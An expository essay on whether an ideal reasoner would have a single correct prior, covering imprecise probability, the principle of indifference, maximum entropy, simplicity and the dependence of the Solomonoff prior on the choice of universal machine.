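# Whether an ideal reasoner would have a single prior: simplicity, Solomonoff induction and imprecise probability

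## The claim that a perfect reasoner has one right prior

Bayesianism is a theory of rational belief and choice. In its standard form, a thinker's confidence in each proposition is a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers obey the laws of probability. The thinker chooses the act whose results are best on average, using these numbers as weights, and revises the numbers by a fixed rule as evidence comes in. The thinker therefore needs a set of numbers to start with, before taking any evidence into account. Bayesians call this set a prior, and they disagree about how far reason alone settles what it should be.

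The disagreement can seem pointless for humans, since nobody can survey every possibility or do all the calculations. It becomes clearer for a reasoner without those limits. If such a reasoner would have exactly one right prior, then the vagueness of human belief is a shortcoming, and people should be trying to approximate a precise number. If not, the ideal may itself be imprecise.

### Credences, priors and a small example

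Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, defines credences, or degrees of belief, as the weights that people give to possibilities according to how plausible they find them, and deliberately use to make decisions. He separates credences from betting odds, which already reflect a decision, and from the probabilities that an observer can infer from someone's choices afterwards. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility under some probability distribution, but that distribution need not match anything the person believes. The separation matters because an agent forced to bet will always end up on one side or the other, whether or not it had a definite number in mind beforehand.

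A probability distribution gives 1 to what is certain and 0 to what is impossible, and it adds: when two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their separate probabilities. On learning some evidence E and nothing else, a Bayesian agent moves to a new credence in a hypothesis H by Bayes' rule:

p(H | E) = p(H) × p(E | H) / p(E)

The first factor, p(H), is the prior credence in the hypothesis. To choose an act, the agent then calculates the expected utility of each one by multiplying the probability of each way the world might be by the value of the act's result there, and adding up the products.

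Suppose that a coin is either fair or double-headed, and that it lands heads three times in a row. Before the tosses, Ann's credence that it was double-headed was 1/2, and Ben's was 1/25. Both accept that three heads are certain if the coin is double-headed and have a probability of 1/8 if it is fair. By Bayes' rule, Ann's credence rises to 8/9 and Ben's to 1/4. A bookmaker then offers each of them a bet that wins 10 if the coin is double-headed and loses 10 if it is fair. Ann expects to gain about 7.8 and accepts, while Ben expects to lose 5 and declines. They saw the same tosses, updated correctly and care about money in the same way, so their choices differ only because their priors did. More tosses would bring their credences closer together, but they have to decide on the bet before seeing any.

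In ordinary life, Ben could defend his 1/25 by saying that trick coins are rare, but then his "prior" already contains evidence from other coins. If we keep asking what he should have believed before he had each piece of evidence, we eventually reach a prior that rests on no evidence at all. Jesse Clifton, who wrote most of the appendix to DiGiovanni's essay, describes an ideal agent's prior in these terms. Before observing anything, the agent has to give some weight to complete theories of the world, each specifying what fundamental entities exist, the structure of space and time, the laws of motion and the initial conditions.

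An ideal agent here is one that knows all logical truths and can instantly compute any probability or expected utility from its priors. The philosopher Richard Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, lists three idealisations behind classical Bayesian theory: its agents are rational (their attitudes are consistent), logically omniscient and "maximally opinionated", meaning that they have determinate beliefs and preferences about everything relevant. He regards the theory as essentially correct for unbounded agents who can form precise judgements about all the possibilities, but he doubts that rationality requires opinions about everything. Opinionatedness is separate from computing power, because a machine that can instantly draw every consequence of a prior still needs the prior. Including opinionatedness in the definition of an ideal agent would therefore settle by definition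 whether such an agent has a single prior.

### Beliefs as a set of distributions

Exactly one probability distribution models the beliefs of an agent with precise credences. Modelling imprecise credences takes a set of distributions, which Bas van Fraassen named the agent's representor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion and who collectively represent one person's beliefs. The person believes whatever all the members agree on and has no settled view where they differ.

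A third observer in the coin example, Cleo, has a representor containing every prior probability from 1/25 to 1/2 that the coin is double-headed. The usual way to update a representor is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in it, so after three heads her credence ranges from 1/4 to 8/9. She doesn't judge the coin more likely to be double-headed, more likely to be fair, or equally likely to be either. The expected value of the bet ranges from a loss of 5 to a gain of 7.8. Under maximality, an agent strictly prefers one option to another only if its expected utility is higher under every distribution in the representor, so Cleo may take the bet or leave it.

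Intervals like Cleo's are convenient summaries of a set of probability distributions, but they can leave out how the probabilities are related. Suppose an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 others, which are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. An agent might have a credence between 0 and 2/3 in drawing blue, and the same interval for yellow. Every distribution in the agent's set makes the probabilities of blue and yellow add up to exactly 2/3, but the two intervals alone don't show this.

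Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* describes a common view that the set of distributions should include every credence function that is in some sense compatible with the evidence. Before any evidence comes in, that test excludes nothing. Principles of rationality must then determine which priors are admissible, and a prior is admissible if it violates no principle the agent accepts.

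### The same question without numbers

Numbers can make imprecision look like a quarrel about decimal places. Clifton prefers to start from comparative judgements of the form "A is at least as likely as B", partly because they come more easily to limited agents and partly because the whole dispute then turns on a single axiom. He lists four properties that such judgements might have:

- Transitivity: if A is likelier than B and B is likelier than C, then A is likelier than C.
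- Completeness: of any two propositions, the agent judges one likelier or judges both equally likely.
- Boundedness: nothing is less likely than an impossible proposition or more likely than a necessary one.
- Separability: if A is incompatible with both B and C, then "A or B" is likelier than "A or C" exactly when B is likelier than C.

These are close to the axioms of Bruno de Finetti, who conjectured that any ordering satisfying his version would match some probability distribution. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg disproved this in a 1959 paper with a counterexample, which Konek describes in *Comparative Probabilities*. It needs only five possible worlds, a to e. An agent judges d more likely than "a or c", "b or c" more likely than "a or d", and "a or e" more likely than "c or d". Writing these judgements as inequalities between probabilities, adding them up and cancelling shows that "b or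 e" must be more probable than "a, c or d". But the agent can rank that last pair the other way round without breaking any of de Finetti's axioms, and then no probability distribution matches all its judgements.

Villegas (1964), in *On Qualitative Probability σ-Algebras*, proved that exactly one probability distribution fits the ordering if it meets two further conditions. The first is monotone continuity, which means that if no event in a growing sequence is likelier than B, their union is no likelier than B either. The second is that the ordering has no atoms, which means that any event with some likelihood can be split into two parts that each have some likelihood. Clifton's summary mentions only continuity, but continuity alone does not guarantee uniqueness. For example, someone who considers only whether it will rain tomorrow, and judges rain likelier than no rain, has complete beliefs,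 but they fit a 0.6 probability of rain as well as a 0.9 probability.

An ideal agent can probably meet this extra condition easily, because it can consider any event together with an endless run of fair coin tosses and so divide the event into pieces as small as it likes. *A foundation for probabilistic beliefs with or without atoms* (Mackenzie 2019) shows that, given monotone continuity, the probabilities are unique even with some atoms, provided the agent judges some atom-free event at least as likely as its complement. So an agent that compares all events in a rich enough range is committed to a precise probability for each.

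Without completeness, you can leave some possibilities uncompared. In Konek's example, a game show has a car behind one of three doors. You are more confident that the car is behind a than b, and more confident in b than c, and you have made no other judgements. Separability still commits you to finding "a or c" likelier than "b or c", but you may decline to compare a with "b or c". Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three doors fit your judgements and make a likelier than "b or c", while 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 also fit but make it less likely. The natural model of your state of mind is the set of all distributions that fit, with "A is at least as likely as B" now meaning that A has at least as high a probability as B under every one of them.

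The general result is in Bradley's *Imprecise Bayesianism*, a chapter of the published version of his book (2017). As Clifton reports it, comparative beliefs that satisfy the other assumptions but not completeness can be represented by a set of distributions if they also satisfy "minimal coherent extendability". Roughly, this means that the missing comparisons can be filled in to give a complete and transitive ordering that agrees with all the comparisons already made ("minimal" refers to a technical clause that stops this from being too easy). Konek gives an exact condition, due to Rios Insua and to Alon and Lehrer, which lets agents leave comparisons open but requires them to draw the consequences of those they make. It concerns two lists of propositions, paired item by item, that contain the same number of truths however the world turns out. If the agent finds each item on the first list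 at least as likely as its partner on the second, except for one pair (A on the first list and B on the second, which may occur several times), then the agent must find B at least as likely as A.

The two representation results show that the disagreement is about completeness, since anyone who says that an ideal agent must have precise credences is saying that it must satisfy completeness. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes on the parallel axiom for preferences, points out that completeness allows indifference but rules out indecision. An indifferent person has determined that two things are equal, whereas an undecided person has not determined how they compare.

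### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"There is no uniquely right prior" can mean several things, and Ann, Ben and Cleo help to separate them.

Permissivism is the view that the same evidence, or the same lack of it, permits more than one state of belief. In its precise form, it allows Ann and Ben to hold different priors, though each holds only one. William James argued that people whose beliefs are consistent with the evidence are free to believe what they like, and the Stanford Encyclopedia places this attitude close to the subjectivism of de Finetti and Frank Ramsey. A permissivist of this kind thinks Ann has nothing to correct when she learns that Ben started with a different prior.

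Imprecise probabilism is the view that when the principles allow several priors, an individual agent's own beliefs should be like Cleo's. Some defenders hold only that imprecision is allowed. Kaplan holds that it is sometimes obligatory, because an agent that assigns a definite number to every hypothesis is not giving the evidence its due.

There may also be one right prior that nobody knows. On this view Cleo's interval expresses uncertainty about a precise number, and more reflection would shrink it. DiGiovanni explicitly rejects this reading of his position, and Isaac Levi and Peter Walley, two of the main developers of imprecise probability, had earlier distinguished imprecise probabilities from unknown precise ones. The difference can affect behaviour. Offered bets on the urn, many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, and also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting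 on "red or yellow". The first preference would require red to be more probable than blue, and the second would require the reverse, so no single distribution fits both. Katie Steele observed that a rational agent that merely could not tell which precise distribution it held would still make choices that some distribution in the set could explain. This shows that a set of distributions differs from an unknown distribution, though it does not show that the urn preferences are rational. An unknown prior is also an odd idea for an ideal agent, because if the correct principles entailed one prior, an agent that accepted them and saw all their consequences would know which.

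Two other sources of imprecision do not affect an ideal reasoner. One is limited computing power. Miriam Schoenfield, for example, argues that evidence always supports a precise credence but that real people, with their limited capacities, need not have one. Her view is compatible with complete precision in the ideal case. The other is a world too complex for the agent to model. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory for agents in that position, and its basic objects, according to the forum post *Imprecise Probability I*, generalise sets of probability distributions. An ideal reasoner can represent every relevant world, so if its beliefs are imprecise, there must be another reason.

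### The argument for a set

Clifton's appendix contains an argument that the reason lies in the principles themselves. He does not number its steps, but it has four premises:

1. Maximising expected utility requires one probability distribution.
2. Evidence fixes an agent's beliefs only relative to a prior.
3. No non-pragmatic principle singles out one prior.
4. A rational agent should not add distinctions that its principles do not support.

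So the beliefs of a rational agent, even an ideal one, form a set of distributions.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of expected utility, since calculating it requires a probability for each state of the world. The conclusion does not strictly depend on premise 1, because premises 2 to 4 already lead to a set of priors. Premise 1 matters because it implies that, if the conclusion is true, the ideal agent cannot simply maximise expected utility and needs another rule for choosing.

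The coin example illustrates premise 2. Bayes' rule turns a prior and some evidence into new credences, so if the prior isn't fixed, the new credences aren't either. Clifton notes that any imprecision left after learning must come from imprecision in the agent's prior beliefs about hypotheses and evidence taken together. Someone could accept this and still reply that the choice of prior stops mattering with enough evidence, which is partly a mathematical question.

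The word "non-pragmatic" in premise 3 restricts the argument to principles about what is plausible, rather than what is useful to believe. DiGiovanni defends the restriction by arguing that appeals to good results tend to be circular. Saying that precise credences lead to better decisions requires a standard for "better", and if that standard is expected utility under a precise distribution, it presupposes the point in dispute. Some pragmatic arguments try to avoid this circularity, most notably those that say imprecise agents are exposed to a sure loss. An opponent who finds one of these convincing can accept premise 3 as written and still insist on a single prior.

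Precise permissivists reject premise 4. They can agree that no principle favours Ann's prior over Ben's but deny that this gives Ann any reason to abandon hers. Clifton thinks that choosing one of many equally reasonable priors amounts to picking at random, and that an agent which does so has a belief for which it can give no reason. The representation theorems don't settle whether rational belief always needs that kind of reason.

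The argument depends mostly on premise 3, though Clifton claims less than the premise says. He concludes that the principles people would endorse on reflection may well fail to single out one prior over the laws of nature, but he doesn't prove that they must fail. He considers the candidate principles one at a time, and a defender of the one right prior needs only one of them to succeed. The oldest tells the agent to spread its credence evenly over the possibilities, which can give conflicting answers when there are two ways of listing them, as when a factory's cubes can be sorted by side length or by volume. The other main candidate is simplicity, including versions that define it precisely by the length of computer programs.

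## Indifference and simplicity as rules for choosing a prior

The principle of indifference requires an agent to give two possibilities equal credence whenever it has no reason to favour one over the other. According to Clifton, the principle is appealing because it avoids arbitrariness, since unequal credences would treat the possibilities differently when the agent sees no difference between them. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, gives a more formal argument. Suppose that the probability of a proposition measures how much reason someone has to believe it. If they had more reason to believe A than B, they would have a reason to prefer A. Someone with no reason to prefer either must therefore give both the same probability.

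Huemer acknowledges that this argument treats the amount of reason for a belief as a quantity. That is a large assumption in a dispute about completeness, because it rules out propositions whose support can't be compared. But someone who grants this assumption still has to decide which possibilities to treat equally.

### The cube factory

In van Fraassen's example, you know only that a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot long, and you want the probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a foot. Spreading your credence evenly over the possible lengths gives 1/2. But a cube with a side of at most half a foot has faces of at most 1/4 square foot and a volume of at most 1/8 cubic foot, so an even spread over areas gives 1/4, and an even spread over volumes gives 1/8. More generally, an even spread over the kth power of the side gives (1/2)^k, so if k can be any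 positive number, you can get any answer strictly between 0 and 1.

Averaging the three answers doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on which measures of size are included. The three answers average 7/24, or about 0.29. But the diagonal of a face is as good a measure of a cube's size as its side, and adding its answer, which is 1/2 again, raises the average to 0.34. Averaging over every power of the side doesn't work either, because the powers have no upper limit and no uniform distribution exists on an unbounded range.

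The whole numbers can't all have the same probability if probabilities must add up over infinite lists. If each number had a probability of one in a million, the first two million would have a total probability of 2, and any other positive value leads to the same problem. If each had a probability of zero, the total would be 0 instead of 1. The same reasoning applies to an endless line cut into pieces of equal length. Requiring probabilities to add up only over finite lists would avoid this, but it would give up the continuity condition in Villegas's theorem, and many different distributions would then treat all the numbers alike. So an average over all the powers has to weight them unevenly. There are many ways to do that, and averaging those weightings would again require choosing weights.

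Clifton gives a less artificial case. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that each of N centuries should start with a probability of 1/N of being the most influential, which requires him to pick a last century. Toby Ord suggested dividing history by people instead. Nobody knows of an upper limit on how many people will live, so an even spread over people is undefined.

### Maximum entropy

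The physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a more general form of indifference in 1957, which also takes account of evidence. Williamson (2023), in *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, describes the version he defends, called objective Bayesianism. Rational credences must obey the laws of probability and fit the evidence, and beyond that they should "equivocate" between the basic outcomes as far as possible. Jaynes's measure of this is the entropy of a distribution:

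H(P) = −Σ P(ω) log P(ω)

The sum is over the basic outcomes ω. Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely, and falls as probability becomes concentrated on a few of them. For example, if the evidence fixes the probability of the first of four outcomes at 0.1, the distribution with the most entropy gives 0.3 to each of the other three.

Objective Bayesians don't all measure equivocation in the same way. The paper *Invariant Equivocation* shows that a rival account by Masterton amounts to taking the centre of mass of all the distributions that fit the evidence. Suppose there are three outcomes, and the evidence shows only that the first has a probability of at least 1/2. Maximising entropy gives it 1/2, while the centre of mass gives it 2/3. But with a finite list of outcomes and no evidence, both rules spread probability evenly, so this disagreement matters less for the choice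 of a prior.

The more serious difficulty is that someone has to supply the list of basic outcomes. Sorting the cubes into ten equal ranges of length gives a different prior than sorting them into ten equal ranges of volume. Williamson proposes using the basic possibilities that the agent's own language can express, arguing that languages evolve to represent the world efficiently and so contain implicit evidence about it. This is reasonable for people, but an ideal agent's prior is meant to come before all evidence, including the evidence implicit in a language.

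Even with a fixed language, Williamson's rule has the awkward result that the properties of one object provide no information about those of another. This is because, with no evidence, the rule makes all complete descriptions of a given set of named objects equally likely. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers 1,000 ravens, of which the first 100 turn out to be black. If ravens can only be black or white and every pattern of colours is initially equally likely, the probability that the next raven is black is still 1/2, and the probability that the other 900 are all black is 1 in 2^900.

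Williamson's theory avoids this by requiring the agent to match its credences to observed frequencies where it can and equivocate only over the rest. This replaces the usual rule of updating a prior on new evidence, which the review *How objective is objective Bayesianism and how Bayesian?* describes as a big surprise to a statistician. So his theory may give a good account of belief after evidence, but it doesn't provide a prior that an agent could learn from using Bayes' rule.

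### Starting from what explains the rest

Huemer accepts that indifference needs a privileged list of possibilities. Under his Explanatory Priority Proviso, that list consists of the most explanatorily basic possibilities, and the agent spreads its credence evenly over them. Causes, for example, are more basic than their effects, and parts are more basic than the wholes they make up.

In one of Huemer's examples, someone draws a marble that may be red, blue or green, then makes sure that a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Treating "on" and "off" as equally likely gives a probability of 1/2 that the marble is red, while treating the colours as equally likely gives 1/3. Huemer chooses 1/3 because the draw determines the state of the lamp. In another example, Sue takes between one and two hours to drive 100 miles. An even spread over times gives a probability of 1/2 that the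 trip took at most an hour and a half, while an even spread over speeds gives 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3 because, over a fixed distance, Sue's speed explains how long she took.

Climenhaga (2019), in *The structure of epistemic probabilities*, argues that ignoring this order leads to absurd results. For example, an urn holds one black ball and one white ball, and I will draw twice, setting aside the first ball I draw. If the first ball is black, the second must be white. If the first is white, I add a green ball to the urn, so the second may be black or green. Treating the three possible histories as equally likely gives black a probability of only 1/3 on the first draw. But I add the green ball only after the first draw, so it cannot affect that draw. Climenhaga's method assigns probabilities to the first draw and then to the second given the first, so the history that starts with black gets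 1/2 and the two that start with white get 1/4 each.

These are good reasons to prefer some ways of dividing possibilities to others, but Smithson points out in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism* that they don't clearly settle van Fraassen's puzzle. One factory might cut the sides to varying lengths, while another pours varying volumes of resin into an adjustable mould. Length is more basic in the first factory and volume in the second, so you would need to decide how likely each kind of factory is.

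Climenhaga allows for this kind of uncertainty by averaging. In a variant of the urn case, you don't know which of the two draws comes first, and he gives each order a probability of 1/2. The history with probability 1/2 in the original case then gets 5/12, and the others get 7/24 each. He leaves open whether weighting the possible orders of explanation leads to an endless series of further weightings. He claims only that any rule for assigning probabilities should start with the basic ones, not that indifference is the right rule. Huemer accepts that sometimes neither description is more basic, and says the probabilities may then be indeterminate.

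### Why laws of nature are harder

An ideal agent's prior must cover complete theories of the world. Within one theory, the proviso gives some guidance about initial conditions, because the theory specifies which quantities are fundamental, and their starting values help explain everything that happens later. If those values have a limited range, the agent can at least make a case for spreading probability evenly over it. The proviso doesn't give the same guidance about laws, because the same law can often be written in several ways, none of which explains the others.

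In one family of theories, gravity weakens with distance r in proportion to 1/r^n, where n is between 1 and 3 and Newton's law has n = 2. An even spread over n gives a probability of 1/2 that n is at most 2. But we could also describe each law by the fraction of the force that remains when the distance doubles, which ranges from 1/2 down to 1/8. This fraction is at least 1/4 when n is at most 2, so an even spread over the fractions gives a probability of 2/3 that n is at most 2. Sue's speed causes her travel time, but neither of these numbers causes the other. Clifton raises the harder case in which the force might be any function of distance, and it isn't clear which functions to include, let alone how to spread credence evenly over them.

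Huemer considers laws in more detail because he wants to use indifference to justify induction. He imagines a process that produces either A or B each time. If every sequence of results is equally likely, a run of As gives no reason to expect another, as with the ravens. He instead spreads credence evenly over the possible objective chances of A, from 0 to 1, on the grounds that the chance explains the results. After i As in a row, the probability that the next result is also A is (i + 1)/(i + 2), which is 99% after 98 As.

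This depends on a disputed view of laws. On the view associated with David Hume, laws only summarise the pattern of events, so the events are more basic than the chances. Huemer's proviso then requires spreading probability evenly over sequences, which he counts against the Humean view. But an agent that has not ruled out the Humean view needs a prior over theories of what laws are, as well as over the laws themselves.

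Huemer also notes that an even spread over chances gives a chance of exactly 1 a prior probability of zero, because it is a single point in a continuous range. No amount of evidence could then confirm a law without exceptions. His first correction gives half the prior to the hypothesis that the process is deterministic, and splits that half equally between "always A" and "never A". The agent can then confirm such a law, but a single A now makes a second one 83% likely, instead of 67% under the original rule. Huemer calls this "scarcely believable". He considers adding a third option, that no law governs the process. If each option gets a third of the prior and the absence of law means an even chance each time, the 83% falls to 72%.

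Smithson questions the assumption that the chance of A stays the same over time. Huemer replies that the agent need only give this assumption some positive prior probability. If the alternative is that past results are irrelevant to future ones, a long run of As will strongly favour a stable chance. But Smithson adds another hypothesis, on which the chance has been stable so far and is about to fall to zero. It predicts the run of As equally well, so the evidence can never favour stability over it. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the probability of another A approaches 1/2, not 1, as the run gets longer.

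The order of explanation doesn't exclude Smithson's hypothesis, because both hypotheses concern laws of the same kind. Smithson finds the same problem when the agent chooses between types of law. Huemer assigns a prior of one third each to deterministic, probabilistic and Humean laws. But if the agent first divides laws into Humean and non-Humean, the Humean view gets one half. Both divisions are on the same explanatory level.

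Many people would reject the sudden fall to zero because it is needlessly complicated. They may well be right, but their reason relies on simplicity instead of indifference.

### Counting the basic things

Occam's razor is the principle that, other things being equal, we should prefer theories that posit fewer kinds of basic things. Clifton again traces its appeal to avoiding arbitrariness. If it is arbitrary to believe in things we have no direct access to, we should believe in as few of them as possible.

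The word "basic" matters because, Climenhaga argues, we should compare the simplicity of hypotheses on the same level of explanation, not the simplicity of everything they imply. In his example, either one male bird or a male and a female reached an island two generations ago. If each pair has five male and five female young, the second hypothesis implies that there are now 62 birds, while the first implies only one. Yet the second is only slightly more complex, because it posits one extra bird at the start.

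Clifton compares two theories of fundamental physics, one with N kinds of particle and three forces, and the other with 17 kinds of particle and four forces. If N is 17 or less, the first theory is clearly simpler, since it has fewer forces and no more kinds of particle. If N is a million, most people would probably call the second simpler. In between, the answer depends on how many extra kinds of particle add as much complexity as one extra force, and the idea of having fewer basic things doesn't determine that number.

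Suppose an agent can say only that a force adds more complexity than 5 particles but less than 10. The agent will judge the first theory simpler when N is at most 22, and the second simpler when N is at least 27. From 23 to 26, the agent can't say which is simpler, although the edges of this range may be vague. These judgements form an incomplete ordering of the theories by simplicity.

To get credences, the agent also has to decide how much less likely each bit of added complexity makes a theory. Suppose it halves the prior for every extra particle, or the equivalent in forces, and these are the only two theories. With N at 25, the first theory's credence is nearly 4/5 if a force is worth almost 10 particles, but just over 1/9 if a force is worth just over 5. Every rate in between gives another prior consistent with the agent's judgements of simplicity, so the natural model of its beliefs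 is the whole set of these priors. Halving was also an arbitrary choice. With N at 17 and a force worth 6 particles, halving makes the first theory 64 times as likely as the second, while reducing the prior by a tenth for each particle makes it less than twice as likely.

A defender of a single prior could reply that there is a correct rate of exchange that we haven't found. Clifton thinks it entirely plausible that simplicity can be made precise enough without arbitrary choices, and equally plausible that it can't. But an ideal agent would already know any rate that its principles entailed, so the defender would have to state a further principle that fixes the rate and explain why a rational agent should accept it.

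Counting also doesn't help us judge Smithson's hypothesis, since a law under which a chance suddenly falls to zero needs no additional particle or force. To call that law less simple, we need a way to measure the complexity of laws. The length of a law's shortest statement is an obvious measure, but it depends on the language we use.

### Deriving the razor from indifference

Clifton mentions a possible way to derive Occam's razor from indifference, without a separate measure of complexity. The agent first divides its credence equally between broad theories, then divides each theory's share equally between its specific versions. A complex theory has more adjustable features and therefore more versions, so each version gets less credence.

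For example, suppose a simple theory has one constant with ten possible values, and a complex theory has two such constants. The simple theory has 10 versions and the complex one has 100. If each theory gets half the prior, divided equally among its versions, each version of the simple theory gets 1/20 and each version of the complex theory gets 1/200. If the data then rule out all but one version of each theory, and those two fit equally well, the simple version is ten times as likely as the complex one, even though the two theories started out equally likely.

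This explains why a theory that could have accommodated almost any data gets less credit for fitting the data we have. It doesn't make a world with three forces likelier in advance than one with four, since the broad theories start out equal. The advantage also depends on dividing the prior between theories first. If the agent instead spreads its credence evenly over all 110 versions, each gets 1/110 and the advantage disappears. Smithson suggests, in defence of the indifference principle, that we should apply it only to possibilities that contain equally many of the most specific hypotheses, which the two theories here do not. Huemer would start with the broad theories, because he thinks the question of what matter is made of comes before the question of what its parts are like.

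Counting versions is also a problem when a constant can vary continuously. Suppose two theories have one constant each and fit the data only if it lies in a particular interval of length 0.1. If the constant can range from 0 to 1 in the first theory and from 0 to 10 in the second, and we spread each theory's prior evenly over its range, then a tenth of the first theory's prior fits the data but only a hundredth of the second's. So the second theory is penalized tenfold, although it has no more constants than the first. The penalty also changes if we describe the second theory by the square of its constant, just as the answer about the cubes changed when we replaced length with area.

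## The Solomonoff prior and the choice of universal machine

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed measuring the simplicity of hypotheses by the length of computer programs instead of sentences. His prior gives some weight to every program that could have printed the agent's observations, and each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) argues that only Occam's razor is general enough to assign a prior in every situation, and that Solomonoff's version of it answers the old question of which prior to start from. No real computer can calculate this prior exactly, because that would require knowing what every program will eventually print. An ideal agent knows all logical truths, so it doesn't have this problem.

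### From programs to predictions

The agent first encodes everything it observes as a string of zeros and ones, so that predicting the world becomes predicting the next bit. The state of the stock market, for example, can be encoded in many ways, and Neth (2022) points out in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that the predictions depend on which encoding the agent uses. He sets this problem aside because the choice of universal machine raises the same worry more directly.

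The machines are Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory and a finite table of rules. They read a program bit by bit from one tape and print their output on another, and they can't erase what they have printed. A universal machine can imitate all the others. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, define it as a machine that has a code word for each Turing machine. Given a program made up of a code word followed by more bits, it prints what the machine with that code word would print on reading those bits.

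The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million ones has low complexity, because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the full list of results would print them.

The obvious next step is to give a string of complexity K a prior of 2^(−K). Hutter explains that such numbers would favour simple strings but need not obey the laws of probability. Solomonoff instead imagined choosing the program at random, by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The tosses spell out any particular program of ℓ bits with a probability of 2^(−ℓ). The prior of a string x is the probability that a random program makes the machine print something that starts with x:

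P(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum is over the programs p whose output starts with x but would not if their last bit were removed. The shortest such program contributes the largest term, but every other one also adds to P(x). After seeing x, the agent assigns probability P(x1)/P(x) to the next bit being 1, where x1 is x followed by a 1.

For example, suppose the agent has seen 000 and only four programs print something that starts this way (a real universal machine would have infinitely many):

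- A 3-bit program, with weight 1/8, prints zeros for ever.
- A 6-bit program, with weight 1/64, prints three zeros and then ones for ever.
- Another 6-bit program prints three zeros and a one, then stops.
- Another 6-bit program prints three zeros, then stops.

The weights add up to 11/64. The program that prints another zero has a weight of 8/64, so the probability of a zero is 8/11. The two programs that print a one have a combined weight of 2/64, so the probability of a one is 2/11. The remaining 1/11 is the probability of the program that prints nothing more.

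### The missing probability

Some programs stop, so Solomonoff's prior is a semimeasure, which means that the probabilities of the possible continuations can add up to less than 1. Wood and colleagues prove that the total is less than 1 after every string on every universal machine, because for any program that prints a string x and continues, there is a longer program that runs it until it has printed x and then stops.

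Neth treats this as a real defect, since there are well-known arguments that credences should obey the laws of probability. The agent can repair it in several ways. It can divide each probability by their total at each step, which gives 8/10 for a zero and 2/10 for a one in the example. It can discard every program that ever stops, which leaves 8/9 and 1/9. Or it can keep the original numbers and interpret the missing 1/11 as the probability that the sequence ends. So the probability that the next bit is a one can be 0.20, 0.11 or 0.18, with the same machine and data.

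Neth mentions the variety of normalisations as a possible source of arbitrariness but doesn't pursue it. An agent that thinks its observations might end has some reason to keep the missing 1/11, but one that wants to exclude this possibility still has to decide how to redistribute that probability.

### What the invariance theorem guarantees

The usual defence of Solomonoff's prior against the charge of language dependence is the invariance theorem. If U and V are universal machines, some string of c bits, which programmers would call a compiler or an interpreter, makes U imitate V. Putting it in front of any program for V produces a program for U that prints the same thing and is c bits longer. So the complexity of any string on U is at most c bits more than its complexity on V.

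The same reasoning applies to the priors. Each program for V has a counterpart for U with 2^(−c) times the weight, so if P is U's prior and Q is V's, then for every string x:

P(x) ≥ 2^(−c) × Q(x)

A compiler in the other direction, perhaps of a different length, similarly limits how far Q(x) can fall below P(x). *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* describes the constant factor as the probability of guessing a compiler.

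Hutter calls Kolmogorov complexity "nearly independent" of the choice of machine. He also says AIXI, his theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under a universal prior, has no adjustable parameters, though he grants that it depends slightly on the machine. But the theorem doesn't require the constant to be small. A 10-bit compiler allows two machines' priors to differ by a factor of 1,024, and a 100-bit compiler allows a factor of about 10^30. For a one-kilobyte (8,000-bit) compiler, the factor has more than 2,400 digits.

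Whether the choice of machine matters depends on what the agent is doing. An extra 8,000 bits hardly matter when compressing a file of a billion bits. But a prediction depends on the ratio between P(x1) and P(x0), and the complexities of those two strings may differ by only a few bits. Suppose that U makes a zero a thousand times as likely as a one, and that U and V each have a 10-bit compiler for the other. Switching from U to V can then change each probability by a factor of up to 1,024 in either direction, so under V a one could be more than a thousand times as likely as a zero.

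### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described this problem in 1955. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for the next emerald.

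"Grue" seems more complicated than "green" because its definition refers to observation. But suppose someone grew up speaking a language with the words "grue" and "bleen", where "bleen" applies to observed blue things and unobserved green things. They would have to define "green" as "observed and grue, or unobserved and bleen", and would find "green" more complicated.

Neth translates the puzzle into programs that print 0 for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one. In Python, a program that prints zeros for ever needs two lines, while his program for ten zeros followed by ones needs six. On a "gruesome" machine, the second pattern has the shorter program. Such a machine can be built by taking an ordinary universal machine and flipping every bit of its output after the tenth. The program that printed zeros for ever now prints ten zeros followed by ones, and the other program now prints zeros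 for ever.

The flipped machine is still universal because it can imitate any machine T. We give it the ordinary code word for a machine that prints T's output with the later bits flipped, and the two flips cancel out. After ten zeros, its prediction is the reverse of the ordinary machine's, so if the ordinary machine assigns a probability of 99% to another zero, the flipped machine assigns 99% to a one.

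Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, proves that the problem isn't peculiar to programs. He supposes that there is an objective relation of evidence favouring one hypothesis over another, and makes these assumptions:

- If the evidence favours one hypothesis over another, it doesn't also favour the other over the first.
- Favouring is substantive, meaning that it sometimes holds between hypotheses and evidence that are logically independent.
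- Some languages are adequate for expressing the evidence and hypotheses, and any language at least as expressive as an adequate one is adequate too.
- Only form matters. If exchanging some predicates in an adequate language turns each hypothesis into the other and leaves the evidence equivalent, then the evidence favours neither.

Titelbaum shows that these assumptions are inconsistent, because a relation that depends only on form can't be substantive. His argument doesn't presuppose completeness, the assumption that evidence ranks every pair of hypotheses.

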